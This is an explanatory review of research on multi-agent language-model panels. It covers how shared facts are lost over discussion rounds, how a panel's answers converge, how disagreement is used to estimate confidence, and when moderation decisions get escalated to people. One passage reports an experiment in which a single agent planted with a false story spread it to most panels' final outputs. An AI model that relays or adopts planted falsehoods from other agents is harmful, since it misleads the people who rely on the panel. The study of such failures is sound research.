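One agent in the passport case started with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. After the first round, its post contained facts 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Its retention, the number of facts in both lists divided by the number of different facts across the two, was 4/7, or 57%. After the third round, only facts 5, 8 and 9 remained, and retention fell to 2/7, or 29%. Fact 8, which the agent had learned from another post, lowered the score. An agent that kept all six of its facts and learned four more would score only 60%, so the panel's retention is the better measure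 of loss.

Wan and colleagues measure the spread of answers with *stance entropy*. If a share *p* of the agents answer yes and a share *q* answer no, it equals

−(*p* log *p* + *q* log *q*).

With natural logarithms, four agents that split evenly have an entropy of 0.69. A three-to-one split gives 0.56, and unanimity gives 0.

### What survived three rounds

The panels consisted of copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash, none of which were among the strongest models of late 2026. Together, the agents' opening posts mentioned almost every fact. The table shows the percentage of important facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds.

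| Model | Ethics, full exchange | Ethics, tree | Ethics, chain | News, full exchange | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

When discussing news, GPT-4.1 panels still mentioned between two and three of about eight important facts, while Qwen panels mentioned about six. This may be simply because GPT-4.1 writes less. When Wan and colleagues asked each model for brief descriptions of 100 news articles, GPT-4.1's descriptions averaged 87 words, Qwen's 133 and Gemini's 146.

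When GPT-4.1 agents discussed ethical cases with full exchange, they kept a fairly steady 76% to 79% of the remaining important facts in each round. They favoured important facts over unimportant ones. Judging from the averages, they kept only about 8% of the facts that GPT-5 had marked as unimportant.

All three models lost more facts on news than on ethics, possibly because fewer agents started with each important news fact and could repeat it. On average, an important fact appeared in about 1.9 of the four sets on news, compared with 2.3 on ethics.

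The layout mattered mainly for GPT-4.1. With all three models, the tree and the chain had kept slightly more of the important facts than full exchange after one round. By the third round, full exchange was ahead by about 11 points on ethics and 5 on news with GPT-4.1, but the layouts stayed within three points of one another with the other two models.

The agents' answers also converged. Stance entropy fell steadily over the rounds in GPT-4.1 panels, and the panels ended up much less divided than people in real online discussions. Some of this convergence probably occurred because agents abandoned answers the experimenters had assigned them, since the later prompts do not repeat the assignment.

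Wan and colleagues also argue that panels drift towards the model's prior opinion. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, layout and type of question, the final majority matched the answer of a single agent that had read the whole background text. But that agent's answer reflected the evidence as well as any prior opinion, so a panel that combined its facts perfectly might match it even more often.

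### Whether the facts were really gone

A fact missing from an agent's last post may still be in the agent's prompt, or a summary may cover it. In the passport case, the agent's last post refers to "numerous reminders" but doesn't mention a passport. Anyone who had followed the discussion would know what the reminders were about.

To allow for summaries, Wan and colleagues told GPT-5 to count paraphrased and implied facts, but not facts that a post only partly supported. A summary could therefore still lose credit for details it had condensed. Human annotators checked posts against the facts and answers assigned to their authors and found match rates of 90% for facts and 98% for answers. Those checks don't show how often GPT-5 overlooked a fact in a later, more condensed post.

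An agent in the third round sees only the second round's posts in its prompt, so it can no longer read a fact that none of them mentioned. The panel has then lost that fact, partly because of the procedure. Wan and colleagues did not test a version that kept each agent's original facts in its prompt.

In a control condition to test whether rewriting alone causes the loss, GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's. On news, these panels lost 19.2% of the important facts, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion. GPT-5 scored both conditions, so a general tendency to miss paraphrases would not explain the difference.

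The control does not show why discussion made the loss worse. Agents may have dropped facts to agree with one another, or they may have run out of room because each had to respond to several posts in one paragraph. The panel's score also depends on how much the agents overlap, since four agents that mention four facts each can cover anywhere from four to sixteen facts in total. A control that added unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

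It is also uncertain which facts matter. Three annotators chose the important fact from each pair they were shown. Their match rate was 76.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Their agreement with one another scored 0.541, compared with 0.947 when they judged a post's answer. Some of the "important" facts that disappeared may therefore be ones a reasonable person would leave out.

### Whether the loss did harm

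GPT-5 compared each set of surviving facts with the full list and judged whether it would seriously mislead a reader. The share of misleading sets rose from 31.0% after one round to 64.5% after three on ethical cases, and from 33.9% to 58.4% on news. Sets with fewer surviving facts were more often misleading, but the correlations were modest (−0.26 on ethics and −0.31 on news), so it also matters which facts survive.

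When Wan and colleagues kept only the facts that every agent still mentioned, about 97% of the ethical sets and 90% of the news sets were misleading. The rates were already about as high after the first round. The agents started with different facts, so they probably shared few of them before they talked.

Another test used only ethical cases on which human readers agreed and a single agent with the full text gave the right answer. After discussion, the panel's majority was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. This does not show that missing facts caused the errors. The single agent had no errors because the cases were selected that way, and Wan and colleagues do not report how the panels would have voted before discussion. If the agents started with assigned answers, as in the main experiment, some had been told to defend the wrong one. A stronger test would be to restore the missing facts and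 check whether the panel corrected its answer.

Panels were also vulnerable to a planted falsehood. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent a false story based on the news article, while the others had true facts. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of final outputs, although a single GPT-4.1 agent that read the whole article recognised every false story. The false agent also reduced retention of important facts in the news task from 32.2% to 19.3%. Wan and colleagues report a much larger drop, from 46.5%, but that starting figure is for their ethical cases.

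Losing facts can improve a decision. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) studied what a final decision-maker should receive from a discussion, using 60 decision tasks they wrote. Each task had five facts favouring the right option, three favouring a rival and four irrelevant ones, and the researchers varied which facts the agents shared. In the usual hidden-profile arrangement, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 54.4% of the time when its notes contained every fact, and 96.7% of the time when it had shorter notes that prioritised facts stated by the fewest agents.

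That rule worked because the rare facts happened to be the useful ones, and it failed badly when the misleading facts were private. Accuracy depended mostly on the balance of facts in the notes. It was 13.5% when the rival answer had two more supporting facts than the right one, 76.0% when the right answer had two more, and 96.2% when it had at least four more. DelibTrace's retention score counts every important fact equally, whichever answer it supports, so it cannot show whether a discussion has shifted the balance of evidence toward one answer.

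### What reduced the loss

Most of the design changes Wan and colleagues tried had little effect. Telling agents to be open-minded or stubborn barely changed how many facts survived, though stubborn agents disagreed for longer.

A panel that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the important news facts, while a panel of three different GPT models kept 35.7%. Wan and colleagues conclude that diverse models slow the loss of facts. But panels made up only of Gemini copies or only of Qwen copies kept more than the mixed panel. Under full exchange, single-model panels averaged 56.2% across the mixed panel's three models. The mixed panel's advantage over the GPT panel may therefore come mostly from including models that keep more facts.

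Wan and colleagues see the loss as a fundamental limitation, because the prompt explicitly asked agents to keep their facts. An experiment in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) suggests otherwise. A strong model relayed a brief of twelve facts six times, each time seeing only the previous message. At least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format, and all of them survived when the prompt asked the model to include every fact and keep names and numbers unchanged. Asking the model to analyse the brief at each step made no measurable difference. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61% to 82% of the facts survived.

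Zeng's agents had one message to copy and no one to argue with, whereas Wan and colleagues asked theirs to respond to several posts and write naturally, like social media users. A capable model can therefore preserve facts over many steps, but may not do so when given an ordinary discussion prompt. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng planted a wrong name in the small model's messages, the name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

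Another remedy is to return to the original material each time. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had eight agents take turns at small text games with hidden rules, each leaving its successor a note of at most 300 characters. On the ten games with the largest losses, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 points out of 5 over the last four turns when each note was based on the previous note and one turn of play. The average rose to 3.47 when the writer could also read the full record of earlier turns. A single agent that played every turn and remembered everything scored 4.24.

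Access to the record recovered 70% of the loss without making the notes longer, and it recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help, and it scored 1.57. These agents had to work out the rules themselves, so some notes lacked a rule because no agent had understood it yet. DelibTrace's agents were given their facts, but they also wrote each text from earlier texts. A panel could avoid that by keeping the original facts in every prompt.

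### Reading a consensus

Agents may agree because they have combined their evidence or because they have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them, and their final answers can look the same in both cases. Continued disagreement doesn't prove that the facts stayed in the discussion either, since the stubborn agents lost about as many facts as the others.

*TRACE* (2026) proposes checks based on a running record of the evidence. A change of belief counts as warranted only if new evidence enters the record in the same turn. Removing a decisive piece of evidence should change the verdict, but removing or rewording a turn that contains only rhetoric should not. A model that took no part in the discussion should also reach the same conclusion from the record alone.

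The record of a panel discussion like those in DelibTrace should include the opening posts, because a newcomer who read only the final posts of a GPT-4.1 panel on a news issue would see about a third of the important facts. But including them helps only if the agents stated their facts. When Imel and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely, a text search found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. A copy of the model that read the whole transcript chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a copy that saw no notes and 89.7% for one that received all the facts.

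## Using the content of a disagreement to predict errors

A system that only counts votes assigns the same confidence to every three-to-two majority. If the agents also write down their reasons, another program can check those reasons for signs that the majority has missed something.

*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested this idea in March with five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The prompts gave each copy a different role: an analytical reasoner, a devil's advocate, a knowledge specialist, an intuitive responder and a systematic verifier. All five answered the same question independently, so DiscoUQ examines their disagreement before any discussion can remove it.

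### Rating the reasons

When the vote is not unanimous, the same model reads all five answers and rates the disagreement in six ways. Suppose three agents answer the gem problem with 595 and two answer 575. In one version, the two minority agents say that a note records 20 missing emeralds, so they count 260 emeralds instead of 280. In the other, they use the same quantities as the majority but make a mistake in the final addition. The table uses invented ratings to show how the two versions would differ. Every rating except the last runs from 0 to 1.

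| Rating | Minority cites a note | Minority restates the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence overlap: how far both sides cite the same facts | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| New information from the minority | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Strength of the minority's argument | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| How certain the majority sounds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Complexity of the reasoning overall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Where the reasoning diverges | Middle | Late |

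Jiang expects the majority to be less reliable when the minority brings strong new evidence, and more reliable when both sides share their evidence and differ only at the end. A vote count gives the majority 60% confidence in both cases.

DiscoUQ's agents have no private notes, so an agent must have recalled any "new information" from training or inferred it from the question. If two agents cite a note that the question doesn't mention, they have invented it, but the model that rates their arguments might still rate it as new and well argued. That model has the same weights as the agents, so it may share their false beliefs.

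### From ratings to a probability

The main version of DiscoUQ uses *logistic regression* to turn the ratings into a probability that the majority is right:

probability = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Here *z* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ratings and the majority's share of the vote. Training on questions with known answers sets the constant and the weights. Unanimous votes get default ratings, such as complete overlap and no minority argument.

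A second version replaces the ratings with seven measurements of the agents' embeddings: the average distance between all five texts, the spread within each side, the distance between the two sides' centres, the minority's distance from the majority's centre, the majority's distance from the overall centre, and the share of the variation that lies in one direction. A third version, a small neural network, combines the ratings, the embeddings and the agents' stated confidence.

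Jiang tested all three on 2,750 questions from four datasets: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), three subjects from MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ARC-Challenge (science). The six baselines were the vote share, two measures of how evenly the votes split, the agents' stated confidence, an embedding distance and an aggregator. The aggregator is one more call to the model, which reads the five answers and gives its own answer and confidence.

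*Discrimination* is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | StrategyQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Average discrimination | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
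| Vote share | 0.647 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| Aggregator | 0.670 | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| DiscoUQ, ratings | 0.706 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.036 |
| DiscoUQ, embeddings | 0.676 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.040 |
| DiscoUQ, everything | 0.689 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.731 | 0.790 | 0.042 |

The ratings predicted errors better than the vote share on three datasets, while the embeddings added almost nothing on average. The ratings did worse on ARC-Challenge, where the panel was right about 96% of the time, so there were few errors to learn from. Weights learned on three datasets and tested on the fourth gave the same average of 0.802, so the ratings do not depend on quirks of a single dataset.

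The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. Jiang trained DiscoUQ on answers labeled right or wrong but compared it with the raw vote share, which always gives a three-to-two majority 60% confidence. Fitting a logistic regression to the vote share alone might have removed much of the baseline's calibration error.

The comparison with the aggregator is also uneven, because the aggregator predicts the accuracy of its own answers, while the ratings predict the accuracy of the majority's. The aggregator's answers were at least 90% accurate across all of MMLU, and the majority's were not. By setting aside doubtful questions, the aggregator could answer 91% of MMLU at 95% accuracy, compared with 66% using the ratings. On TruthfulQA the ratings did better, by 78% to 71%. Among the most divided votes, the aggregator was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by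 0.736 to 0.711. Having a model answer again may sometimes be more useful than having it rate the disagreement.

### Which ratings mattered

Jiang tested the importance of individual ratings only on StrategyQA, by removing them one at a time. Removing the majority's apparent certainty lowered discrimination from 0.706 to 0.683, while removing either the complexity rating or the vote share lowered it to 0.699. The paper lists no result for removing the rating of the minority's new information. The most useful single rating therefore concerned the majority's tone rather than its evidence. This test can understate a rating's value if the other ratings partly duplicate it. Together, the ratings raised discrimination by about 0.07 over the vote share alone.

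Among the divided StrategyQA votes with high evidence overlap and late divergence, the majority was right on 60.3% of 116 questions. When overlap was low, it was right on only two of eight. The difference fits Jiang's expectation, but eight questions are too few to rely on.

The ratings helped less when the agents had different weights. When Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen agents with Llama-3.1-8B, the vote share predicted accuracy better than before. The ratings' advantage over it shrank from 0.059 to 0.012 on StrategyQA and from 0.069 to 0.023 on TruthfulQA.

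### Overturning a majority

A system can also use an estimate of reliability to decide when to side with the minority. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them. GPT-4o rated the content of each disagreement, including whether the minority brought new evidence or found an error. A program made of many small decision trees combined these ratings with records of who had changed position, who had endorsed whom and how the votes had moved.

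The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 30 questions. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the net gain was still 25. Without the records of how the agents had debated, which also noted when each side introduced new arguments, it was 20. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the winner itself, it made 70 corrections and 94 new mistakes. In most of the program's nine mistakes, the wrong minority held its position and offered apparently independent arguments, much as a correct minority would.

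These gains are probably too optimistic, because He and colleagues chose how cautious the program should be on each dataset using that dataset's own results. The best single setting for all six datasets, also chosen after seeing the results, gained about 19 questions.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a more targeted comparison. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps, so the agents' solutions form a tree that branches where they diverge. A model then compares the next few steps of each branch. In the gem problem, it might only need to check whether twice 140 is 280. With small Llama and Qwen models, the method scored about 3.2 points higher than majority voting on average. On grade-school maths, it chose the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority of agents had it. Part of the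 gain may come from training the comparing model not to follow the majority. The program uses embeddings to decide which steps to merge, so it could merge two steps that differ only in a decisive number.

### The same reasons and different decisions

On some questions, agents may disagree because they have different priorities. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, June 2026) proposes a way to handle such cases in content moderation. Five copies of one model decide whether to keep or remove a post. Their prompts tell them to emphasise harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. A program then checks whether their decisions match and whether the embeddings of their reasons are similar.

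Each of the four combinations has a default action, but other rules can override it, for example when a post carries legal risk. The table also gives results from a larger test in October, described in *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026). The test used GPT-5.4-Nano and 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset that keeps every human rating. Decisions counted as the same when four of the five votes matched. Human disagreement is the spread of people's ratings, scaled from 0 to 1.

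| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Default action | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Accept, and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | Accept | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | Seek more context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | Ask a person | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed least about posts on which the agents agreed for different reasons. For example, if a post threatens someone and gives their home address, one agent might remove it because of the danger and another because of privacy law. The decision would stand even if one of these reasons were wrong. Agents that agree for similar reasons may just be repeating one line of thought. That could explain why people disagreed more about those posts, but 41 posts are too few to show it. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared seven models' scores for company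 calls and also found that similar scores and similar justifications did not always go together.

When agents give similar reasons but decide differently, Wawer and Chudziak suspect a conflict of values. In a factual task, the same pattern would more likely indicate a mistake, as in the gem example, where the agents share all their facts and one side adds them up wrongly. One post in the October study was a complaint that an unnamed group had "completely lost touch with reality" and was destroying what others had built. Agents that focused on harm and community norms favored removing it, while those that focused on free expression and the law favored keeping it. More evidence might not settle how much weight each concern deserves.

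But Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot identify why the agents disagreed. The agents may also have disagreed because it was unclear who "these people" in the post were. The prompts assigned the agents their priorities, so the disagreement shows that the decision depends on those priorities, not that the agents hold values of their own. Because embeddings can miss a changed fact, the program may misclassify a factual dispute as a conflict of values.

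### When to call in people

The October study tested whether the four combinations could pick out the quarter of posts on which people disagreed most. The combinations scored 0.72 on discrimination, compared with 0.66 for how evenly the votes split and 0.68 for the difference in reasons alone. A program trained on human disagreement scored 0.73. On F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, the four combinations scored 0.59 and the trained program 0.56. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 had similar F1 scores. The advantage over reasons alone disappeared when all five agents had identical prompts.

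Most of the predictive signal seems to come from whether the agents agreed. Average human disagreement was about 0.38 when they did and 0.74 when they didn't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that different models disagreed much more on texts that divided human annotators. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) used the distance between agents' reasons to choose passages for people to review, and the October study builds on that measure.

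The amount of human work required is a practical obstacle. In the June test of 600 posts, the rule caught 84.5% of the most disputed posts, but only 40.1% of the posts it flagged were in that group. These rates imply that it flagged about 420 posts, far more than the 76 with similar reasons and different decisions. Reviewing 420 randomly chosen posts would have caught about 70% of the most disputed ones. Both studies also predict disagreement among people rather than errors by the agents, and neither tested whether asking professional moderators improves decisions.

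Asking people only about disagreements would also miss unanimous mistakes. DiscoUQ has a similar weakness because it gives every unanimous vote the same default ratings. Jiang reports a discrimination of 0.59 among unanimous votes on StrategyQA, which is hard to reconcile with identical ratings.

In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when unanimous votes are worth checking, using nine simulated voters instead of language models. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases shared evidence misleads them all and each is wrong 90% of the time. All nine are right in about 0.9 × 0.8⁹ = 12.1% of cases and all nine are wrong in about 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9%, so about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong.

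Suppose a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the cases. Checking the closest votes leaves 9.98% of final answers wrong, while checking at random leaves 9.41%. The best policy is to check unanimous votes first, which leaves 6.73% wrong. If misled voters are wrong 80% of the time instead, only 10% of unanimous votes are wrong, and the closest votes are the best ones to check. A designer can find out which case applies by checking a sample of answers that includes unanimous ones. The calculation assumes that misleading evidence does not affect the verifier, which may be false if the verifier reads the same documents.

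### Checking the ratings against known evidence

DiscoUQ could not check whether a supposedly new fact was really new, or true, because its agents all had the same evidence. A hidden-profile task would allow this check. An experimenter could give one agent a decisive fact, then compare the ratings of new information when the agent states that fact, paraphrases the shared facts, or states an invented fact of similar length. A useful rating should be high for the real fact and low for the paraphrase. If it is also high for the invented fact, the system needs to check claims against the documents. The same test could show whether, for a given vote count, the ratings predict that the majority is wrong.

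No published study seems to have made this full comparison. The nearest is Consilience, by Babu and colleagues, in which a model rates each message on HiddenBench for new evidence and repetition. They knew each agent's private facts but did not report how well the ratings matched them. With Qwen3-8B, a small network that steered the discussion using only measures of new evidence, repetition and premature agreement succeeded on 82.2% of tasks, compared with 75.6% for one using only the panel's uncertainty and disagreement.

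This suggests that the content of messages is more useful than the amount of disagreement, but the evidence is weak. If the test had 45 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the difference was three tasks. A network given both kinds of information scored only 77.8%. In another test, letting the agent that disagreed most speak next worsened Consilience's score for the state of the discussion more than choosing a speaker at random, so strong disagreement did not reliably identify the agent with the most useful thing to say.

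When researchers know what private evidence each agent holds, they can also tell whether a panel failed because its agents shared too little or because it misjudged what they shared. Mansuri and colleagues measured how often the shared notes were sufficient to determine the answer, and how often the panel was right when the notes were sufficient. A panel's accuracy was roughly the product of these two rates. Researchers cannot identify the notes that agents withheld by rating their written reasons.
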